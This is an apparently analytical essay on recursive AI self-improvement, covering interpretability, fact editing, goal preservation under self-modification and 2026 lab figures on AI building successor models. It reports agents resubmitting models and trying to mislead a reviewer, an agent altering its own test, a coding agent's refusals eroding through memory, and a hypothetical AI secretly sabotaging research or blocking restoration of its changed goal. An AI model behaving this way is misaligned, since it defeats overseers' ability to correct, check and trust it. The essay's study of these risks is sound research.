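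Such graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. People still do most of the interpretation, and a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after researchers discard the less important ones. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a program that groups the features automatically, but reports results for only two graphs, both about capital cities.

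Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt, and redesigning the model would require knowing what the same weights do on all other prompts. Explaining answers to a quarter of prompts therefore doesn't mean understanding a quarter of the model.

### The 2026 workspace result

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a broader method called the Jacobian lens. The lens links each word in a model's vocabulary to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find these directions, the researchers measured how small changes to the activations affect the words the model is likely to produce at that point or later, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Researchers can use the lens to list the words the model is currently disposed to say, including words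 that never appear in its answer.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. During the copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed soccer just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

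About 25 of these word directions are active at once. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations but affect the model's answers more than that share suggests. The researchers split their measured representation of a concept into the part the lens can express, which held 6–7% of the representation's variation, and the remainder. When they swapped only the first part, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

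Suppressing the most active word directions affected tasks very unevenly. In the strongest version of the intervention, accuracy on two-step questions, like the one about Dallas, fell almost to zero. Accuracy hardly fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written text then held information that the activations would otherwise have to hold.

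This is some evidence against the strongest form of the code-and-data argument. Gradient descent seems to have partly separated flexible reasoning from routine processing, although nobody trained for this separation. But the lens mostly shows the contents of the reasoning, not the procedure. Seeing "nine" and then "seven" shows that the model squared 3 and subtracted 2, but not how its weights square or subtract, which is what a redesigner would want to improve. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express, and it shows little that is meaningful in the first third of the layers.

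### Editing single facts

The rugby experiment changed the model's activations for one answer. To make a change last, researchers have to edit the weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing one fact at a time. They first garbled the name of a subject in the model's input, then restored the original activations at one place after another to see where this brought back the right answer. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last word of the name, had the largest effect.

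They treat part of such a layer as a table $W$ that turns a pattern $k$ for the subject into a pattern $v$ carrying facts about it. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they find a pattern $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" and change the table so that $k$ leads to it. In simplified form,

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

A subject whose pattern is at right angles to $k$ keeps the same output. If the pattern overlaps with $k$ by 10%, the output shifts by 10% of the edit, which may be too little to notice. But 100 such shifts from different edits, in unrelated directions, typically add up to as much as one whole edit ($\sqrt{100}\times 10\%$). The full method reduces this interference by accounting for which patterns are common, but it can't eliminate it.

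A successor method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. But in 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that models edited one fact after another gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, and then sometimes collapsed after a single further edit. The group later traced ROME's sudden collapses to an inconsistency in its code, so some of the damage was avoidable.

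Edits also tend to leave related facts unchanged. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to make such further changes. In the same year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a model stores a fact hardly helps to predict which layer is best to edit. Interpreting a network correctly is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for editing it successfully.

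### Turning networks into programs, and training readable ones

The most direct way to attempt a redesign is to convert a network into ordinary code. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT built MIPS, a system that automatically converts small recurrent networks. It searches for a simple set of internal states, derives the rules for moving between them, and writes those rules as a Python program. On 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, it recovered a correct program for 32. GPT-4, given examples of each task but not the network, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

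A success rate of about half is impressive for a fully automatic method, but people had chosen tasks that have short programs. Much of what a language model has learned, such as which words go together or what is in a particular novel, probably can't be written as a short program. For this knowledge, extraction could at most produce a compact procedure that consults a very large store of learned material, and nobody has extracted such a procedure from a large model.

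Another approach is to train networks that are readable from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published small language models in which training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks in Python code were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. One circuit, simple enough for a programmer to follow and rewrite, closes a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. Early neurons detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

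These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. If the ratio held at full size, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost at least $10 billion. Better methods may reduce this cost, but for now a laboratory that wants a readable successor would have to accept a much weaker one.

No published system appears to have improved itself by analysing its own weights. In the nearest work, one model examines another. In 2023, for example, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, but most of the explanations scored poorly. *Verbalizable Representations* includes tests in which a model could usually name a concept that researchers had inserted into its activations. This self-knowledge is limited because it depends on the small part of the activations linked to words, and no one has shown a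 model using it to write better weights.

### Cannell's prediction

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, predicted in 2021 that networks would become harder to understand as they took over their own design. Like Clune, he expected automatic search to keep replacing human design, and he expected the next systems to rearrange their own architecture and learning rules while running. They might discard human ideas about architecture altogether, as AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge of Go. Researchers would then have to analyse a system that changes while they study it and may be spread over many organizations' computers. Cannell was exploring a bad case and did not consider interpretability doomed, but he thought its cost would grow faster than anyone's willingness to pay for it.

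One reader replied that self-optimizing networks might be easier to understand. The brain has separate regions for vision, hearing and movement, whereas the language models of the time passed everything through a single stack of layers. A network that could arrange itself might develop specialized parts like the brain's. These parts would have to exchange information, which favours common formats, and the network would still need components to translate between those formats and human language. Researchers could translate its intermediate steps in the same way.

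The workspace result supports part of this reply. It describes a common format, tied to words, that many parts of Anthropic's model read from and write to more readily than they do other activations. But the model has a fixed architecture that people designed, and about 90% of the variation in its activations lies outside this format.

Cannell answered that readable inputs and outputs do little to guarantee that a system can be understood. A computer from the 1950s and a modern one both print text that people can read, but the modern one is far harder to understand. He also argued that the brain's regions arose because long connections between neurons take more resources, a pressure that barely exists for networks simulated on ordinary chips. The reader suggested creating such a pressure by training the main network so that smaller ones could easily learn from it. Cannell expected any such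 requirement to reduce performance, since the amount of sparsity best for readability is unlikely to be the amount best for ability. The inefficiency of OpenAI's sparse models fits his expectation, though they are small and the technique is new.

### Automated interpretability as a new route

Cannell suggested that people might have to leave the analysis of such systems to other AI systems they already trusted. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 essay, argues that this would itself be dangerous, because an AI that was good enough at interpretability could write down the algorithms its own network runs and replace parts of the network with ordinary code. It could then improve that code directly, as Yudkowsky had imagined, without a new training run. The AI could rewrite only the parts that do its general reasoning and leave others, such as those for visual or aesthetic judgement,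 as trained components, so it would not need to make the whole network readable.

If a trained network could be understood well enough to be redesigned, this would remove the retraining delay that slows the training-code route. It would also weaken arguments based on scaling laws, which describe the gains from more training, not those from a better algorithm.

The essay lists what has to be true for this to happen. Conversion from networks to algorithms must be possible, the resulting code must be easier to reason about than weights, each improvement must lead to more than one further improvement, and hand-written algorithms must be able to exceed what deep learning can reach. It treats the assumption that the extracted code would run efficiently as the shakiest, since chips are already extremely good at the matrix multiplications that networks use. The evidence from small networks supports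 only the first two conditions, and only for tasks that have short programs. The assumption that improvements multiply is at issue throughout the debate on recursive self-improvement, and readable code does not establish it, since EURISKO stopped improving even though engineers can read all of its code.

The essay's remedy is to forbid AI systems from examining their own weights. One commenter objected that a ban would have a drawback, because interpretability would also let people detect undesirable goals as they formed. Another pointed out that developers usually have in mind external tools for inspecting a model, but agreed that an AI would probably gain access to those tools if they made it more capable.

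In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares predicts that people who work out how a network functions will notice where it is inefficient or works against itself, and that fixing these faults will make AI more capable before anyone learns how to give it good goals. This is plausible, because training can hide faults. One programmer spent days tracing disappointing accuracy to a bug in a multiplication routine that gradient descent had been compensating for.

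In at least one case, the workspace research first learned something about how a model works and then used it to find a better way of training. The research suggested that a model's silent reasoning runs through things the model might say, so the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. When they suppressed the word directions that this training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. People still had to devise the method, and it changed what the model learned from rather than editing its weights directly.

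## Whether goals survive repeated self-modification

When researchers trained a model to state ethical principles, they changed it once and checked the result themselves. A self-improving system would go through many changes, with earlier versions making or checking most of them.

### How errors add up

Yudkowsky's reliability argument implies that even rare failures add up. If each change independently has a 99% chance of preserving the goal and nothing corrects a failure, the goal has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 changes.

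Checking helps a great deal. If a test catches nine out of ten bad changes before they take effect, the failure rate per change falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the goal survives 50 changes with a probability of 95%. Repair after the fact also helps. Suppose that in each round an intact goal has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a wrong goal has a 20% chance that somebody notices and restores it. In the long run, the goal is intact in

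$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.01} \approx 95\%$$

of rounds, however long the series. Each failure still lasts five rounds on average, which may be long enough to do serious harm.

Repairing a changed goal requires a record of the original and a system that lets people restore it. A system whose goal has changed has a reason to hide the change or prevent its reversal. If the chance of repair drops to 1% per round, the goal is intact only half the time.

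Errors that share a cause can make the outcome better or worse. If the only danger is a single flaw in the training process, and there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists, the goal has a 99% chance of surviving all 50 changes. But a judge trained by the same process may have the same flaw and approve every bad change.

Goals can also shift gradually. Fifty small, equal shifts in unrelated directions typically add up to about seven times the size of one shift ($\sqrt{50}$), while 50 in the same direction add up to 50 times its size. A biased evaluator shifts goals in the same direction every round, so it can do more damage than random errors of the same size.

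### Proofs and the Löbian obstacle

The Gödel machine avoids accumulating errors by requiring a proof for every change. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what such a system could prove about its successors. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Consider an agent that acts only after proving, from a set of axioms $T$, that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. The successor will find proofs that the agent can't foresee, so the agent needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves from $T$ is true. But a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Writing $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", it says:

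$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P.$$

To vouch for every proof from $T$, an agent would have to prove "if $T$ proves $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$". By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove $0 = 1$, which would make its axioms contradictory and its proofs worthless. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that everything its successor proves is true, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

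The agent can still check any particular proof line by line. But requiring its faster successor to submit every decision for checking would remove much of the benefit of building one.

One workaround is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms, which its parent's stronger axioms can prove sound. An agent that starts at level 50 can then approve only 50 generations of successors. Another version leaves the level as an unspecified number and lets each agent trust proofs from one level below its own. Because the starting number is never fixed, parent and successor can use the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that such technical methods can get around the obstacle, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow if it reasons with probabilities.

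*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that question. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, since such an agent can be very confident in its successor without proving that it is always right. Armstrong had not shown that these agents would tile. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximize expected utility.

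Critics doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice, since engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs. Defenders reply that a long series of changes requires far more confidence in each change than ordinary reasoning provides. For a goal to have a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, each change must have less than about a 1 in 100 billion chance of failing to preserve it.

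A proof that a system's goal survives self-modification needs an exact statement of the goal and of what the system does, and nobody can write either for a large language model. Trained networks therefore have a more basic problem than the Löbian obstacle, and solving that obstacle would not fix it.

### Testing changes with an error budget

A less demanding approach accepts a change when tests show it is sufficiently unlikely to be bad. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system proposes a change, freezes the modified version and compares it with the current one on fresh examples. It adopts the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

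An ordinary test that lets through 5% of useless changes is too weak for a long series. If a system tested 50 useless changes this way, it would have a 92% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget $\delta$ for the whole series and give test number $k$ the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

If the total $\delta$ is 5%, the first test may have at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless or harmful change, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Because $1/(k(k+1))$ equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the shares of the first 50 tests add up to $\delta \times 50/51$, and the total never exceeds $\delta$ for any number of tests. The probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement therefore stays below 5%.

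Later tests need more evidence. Suppose a change raises the average score by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and we want the system to accept it nine times out of ten. According to a formula in the paper, about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough on the first test and about 116,000 on the fiftieth. Small improvements are a bigger problem than long series, since halving the improvement quadruples both numbers.

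In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it relied on a quick check of eight examples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed almost nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test also made no errors there and needed slightly fewer comparisons. In simulations with noisier scores, the budget prevented more errors than the ordinary test but also rejected more useful changes, and the final scores were lower. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect.

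Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points on fresh samples, and the system adopted it. The second change appeared to raise accuracy by 0.4 points during development, but the gain disappeared in the confirmation test, so the system rejected it. These two decisions from one run show that the procedure works as intended, but not how it would perform over hundreds of decisions.

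Applying such tests to goals is harder. People would mainly want to know that a change doesn't damage the goal, not that it improves it, and a test for "no noticeable damage" can let a small loss through every time. If each accepted change lowers a safety score by 1%, 50 changes lower it by 39%. Statisticians call a similar effect in updates to medical software "bio-creep". Comparing each version with the original, as well as with the version just before it, would expose the gradual loss.

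Ruling out rare failures also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than one in a million cases, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. At the error level allowed for the fiftieth change, they need almost 11 million. The trials must also resemble the situations the system will face later, including those in which it can detect that it is not being tested.

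The guarantee covers only the chosen score, and it holds only if the system can't alter the test. An agent did alter its test in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Wu and colleagues don't let the system change the evaluator, the test data or the error budget. They also prove that if each test can provide only limited evidence, a fixed lifetime error budget allows only a finite number of accepted changes on average. An endless series of improvements would need ever stronger evidence or a different kind of guarantee.

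### What trained systems pass on

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

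They repeated the experiment with a model that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and a small change $t$ turns the starting model into the teacher. Let $J$ describe how each output responds to each weight. If the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, its first small step of gradient descent changes its weights by $s = \eta J^{\top}Jt$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Then

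$$s \cdot t = \eta\,\lVert Jt \rVert^2 \geq 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever examples it imitates. A lesson about numbers can therefore carry a preference for owls.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families. This offers little protection to a system that trains on its own output, since its teacher and student come from the same family. But the same mechanism would also help to pass on good traits. It makes filtering training data for dangerous content an unreliable safeguard, but it doesn't make goal preservation impossible.

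An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. In the same year, Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues used the term "misevolution" for harmful side effects of an agent's own improvement. They studied changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder collected memories of its work on ordinary programming tasks. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

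The memories came from tasks where complying was right, and no attacker had tampered with them. The agent apparently carried the habit of complying over to requests it should have refused. Reminding it to treat memories only as references reversed part of the damage. Similarly, a customer service agent whose memory links refunds with high ratings could start giving refunds that nobody asked for.

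These experiments compare behaviour before and after one stretch of training or experience, so they don't show what happens over many generations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a September 2026 survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues, similarly says that much of the existing research reveals failures that could become worse under recursive self-improvement without showing that they accumulate.

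The survey identifies six ways in which safety can deteriorate: shifting priorities, accumulating errors, contaminated experience, weakening safeguards, distorted evaluation and inheritance by successors. One failure can involve several of them. For example, a coding agent might find a way around a permission check, while its evaluator sees only that the task succeeded. The agent might then store the trick as a reusable skill. If developers later train a new model on work that used the trick, deleting the skill would no longer remove the behaviour.

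Selection can make a loop less safe even if the proposals do not get worse. In the survey's example, one proposed change leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and another in 30%. Picking between them at random gives an average of 20%. If the more harmful change always scores better on the task, selecting by score gives 30%.

Checking changes one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. For example, one update might let an agent keep passwords in its notes, and another might let it publish its notes online. Each update could pass a test that the two together would fail. Gong and colleagues consider it an open problem which safety properties survive such combinations. To measure the effect of self-improvement itself, they propose starting two identical systems, letting only one change, and regularly giving both the same outside test.

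### AI systems that correct other AI systems

AI agents could do some of the work of correcting unwanted behaviour in other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The agents proposed training methods and tried each for about 30 minutes on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

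A separate evaluator scored every trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It gave a total score of zero to any model that failed to improve on even one benchmark, and it rejected models that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

The top-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

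Another experiment is closer to recursive self-improvement because a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

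So the chance of repair in the earlier calculation could be fairly high for failures that somebody has already identified and can measure. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a self-improving system would go through. The agents also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

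*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AIs doing alignment research, even if they aren't sabotaging it, may produce convincing work with a systematic error that neither they nor human reviewers notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system is safe when it isn't. Such errors are most likely on questions without a clear test, such as whether a model would behave differently once it had real power. Benchmarks make them less likely in the experiments on the ten failures, but can't show that those failures are the ones that matter.

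### Whether an AI would avoid improving itself

If goal preservation is this difficult, a system that cares about its goal might refuse to modify itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this makes recursive self-improvement less likely than people usually assume. Salib reasons that a more capable successor could threaten the AI that creates it for the same reasons that a more capable AI could threaten people. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short essay, makes the same argument and concludes that a sudden takeoff by a misaligned AI is very unlikely.

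Training a successor with the same reward does not ensure that it keeps the same goals. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into clips. It then trains a better successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers casting and learns to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's values it wastes metal.

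Trained systems can learn goals that differ from what their training rewarded. In one experiment that Salib describes, a program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave the program twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

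Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making sure a successor shares its goals. He expects them in that order because deliberate self-improvement requires understanding that a better system might act differently, and because an aligned improvement is only one of many possible improvements. An AI at roughly human level would then stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. Competing AI systems might still pressure one another to continue, but Salib thinks they could agree to hold back, perhaps by showing one another their code.

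The argument holds only if the AI is uncertain about its successor's goals and also expects to lose more by improving than by staying as it is. Suppose an AI would achieve 10% of its aims unchanged, while a successor would achieve 90% if it kept the goal and nothing if it didn't. Improving is then the better choice if the goal has more than an 11% chance of surviving. Even 50 successive changes, each with a 99% chance of preserving the goal, would be worth the risk. If the AI could already achieve 80% of its aims unchanged, the goal would need an 89% chance of surviving, so an AI that can satisfy its goal nearly as well without improving has far more reason to hold back.

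Critics also point to many improvements that carry little risk to an AI's goals, such as getting faster chips, collecting better information, building specialized tools, or running temporary copies of itself and deleting them after each task. These gains might then help it check more ambitious changes. Salib answers that copies may compete if each values only its own success, and that even a large increase in speed could change how a system behaves. He accepts that some changes are less risky but expects them to be less transformative. That expectation is uncertain, since a thousand fast copies of a good researcher could accomplish a lot without any change to their weights.

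Keeping a backup offers limited protection against changes to a system's goal. If the goal changed, the new version would have a reason to prevent anyone from restoring the old one, so something outside the system would have to decide whether to restore it.

An AI might also fail to recognize the danger, or recognize it without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why a successor might threaten its creator, but a system can explain an argument without being guided by it. A system could also improve through trial and error without having any view about its future goals. Salib excludes such systems from his argument, though they include much of what researchers are now building, because he is responding to the traditional picture of an AI that improves itself to achieve its aims.

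Competition can also change the calculation. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may achieve almost nothing by staying as it is, so even a small chance that a successor keeps its goal could be worth taking. People face a similar pressure when they build more powerful AI because they expect a rival to do so anyway.

Finally, the AI may not have a choice. Sonnet 5 helped train a stronger model because researchers gave it that task. Salib suggests that a reluctant AI might secretly resist, for example by adding bugs to research code or corrupting data, but it would have to deceive its supervisors. If they noticed, they could train the reluctance away or use another model.

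## What the laboratories' records show about AI building its successors

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of the work of building new models they now give to existing ones. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code or the hours that agents ran. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether each model helps its makers build a better one sooner than they otherwise would, which is harder to measure. Google DeepMind had already reported a small effect of this kind when AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

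### Code and experiments at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase that May. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic's own records. The company warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

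Staff estimates are lower but not much more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

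A timed test gives a better comparison between models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic says they don't describe the speedup of real training runs.

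Anthropic also tested whether Claude can decide what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. However, when Anthropic picked 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second would be preferred to the researcher 42% of the time.

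Claude did much better on a complete project with a clear score, which tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

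### The share of research that Claude leads

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human in the loop.

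By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal documents. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company planned to let independent evaluators monitor its main measurements.

Claude's share of the work does not measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the rest would increase the speedup, but the index does not measure how much time that help saves.

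People's attention already limits what the agents can do. In August, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an article on an internal study that Anthropic released in October, reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Running more agents would not help much if they also had to wait for the same people.

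### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

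By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI per day at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, but the company's computing power had grown too, so agents may not explain the whole increase. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

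OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge the results, excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

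The technology writer Ramez Naam disagreed about the trend, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Flat results would not rule out progress, since researchers may have given the agents harder problems that still took a person the same number of hours. On either reading, the growth in agent hours is a poor measure of the growth in useful research. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest.

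### What agents still leave to people

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better, but these cases show why counting finished code or completed experiments can overstate how much research agents have done.

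Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI when he spoke to Schlak, said that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. They also have to check what it writes line by line, because it too often invents something that doesn't work. A truly self-improving system, he said, would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself.

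Anthropic has begun to automate that checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. A test on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on Anthropic's website. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs.

In response to doubts about Claude's judgement, Anthropic says that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says Claude is good at much of this, so people who only choose directions can oversee far more work. This fits the record of many small algorithmic improvements, but it also means that choosing directions and checking work slow everything else down. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

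### How fast the models improve

The most direct evidence is how fast new models improve. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the testing and safety document published with the model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, though this didn't rule out a smaller effect. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

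METR, an outside group, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

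METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

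METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the causes simply add up, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, though the upper end of METR's range is not. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the results showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

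The public cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

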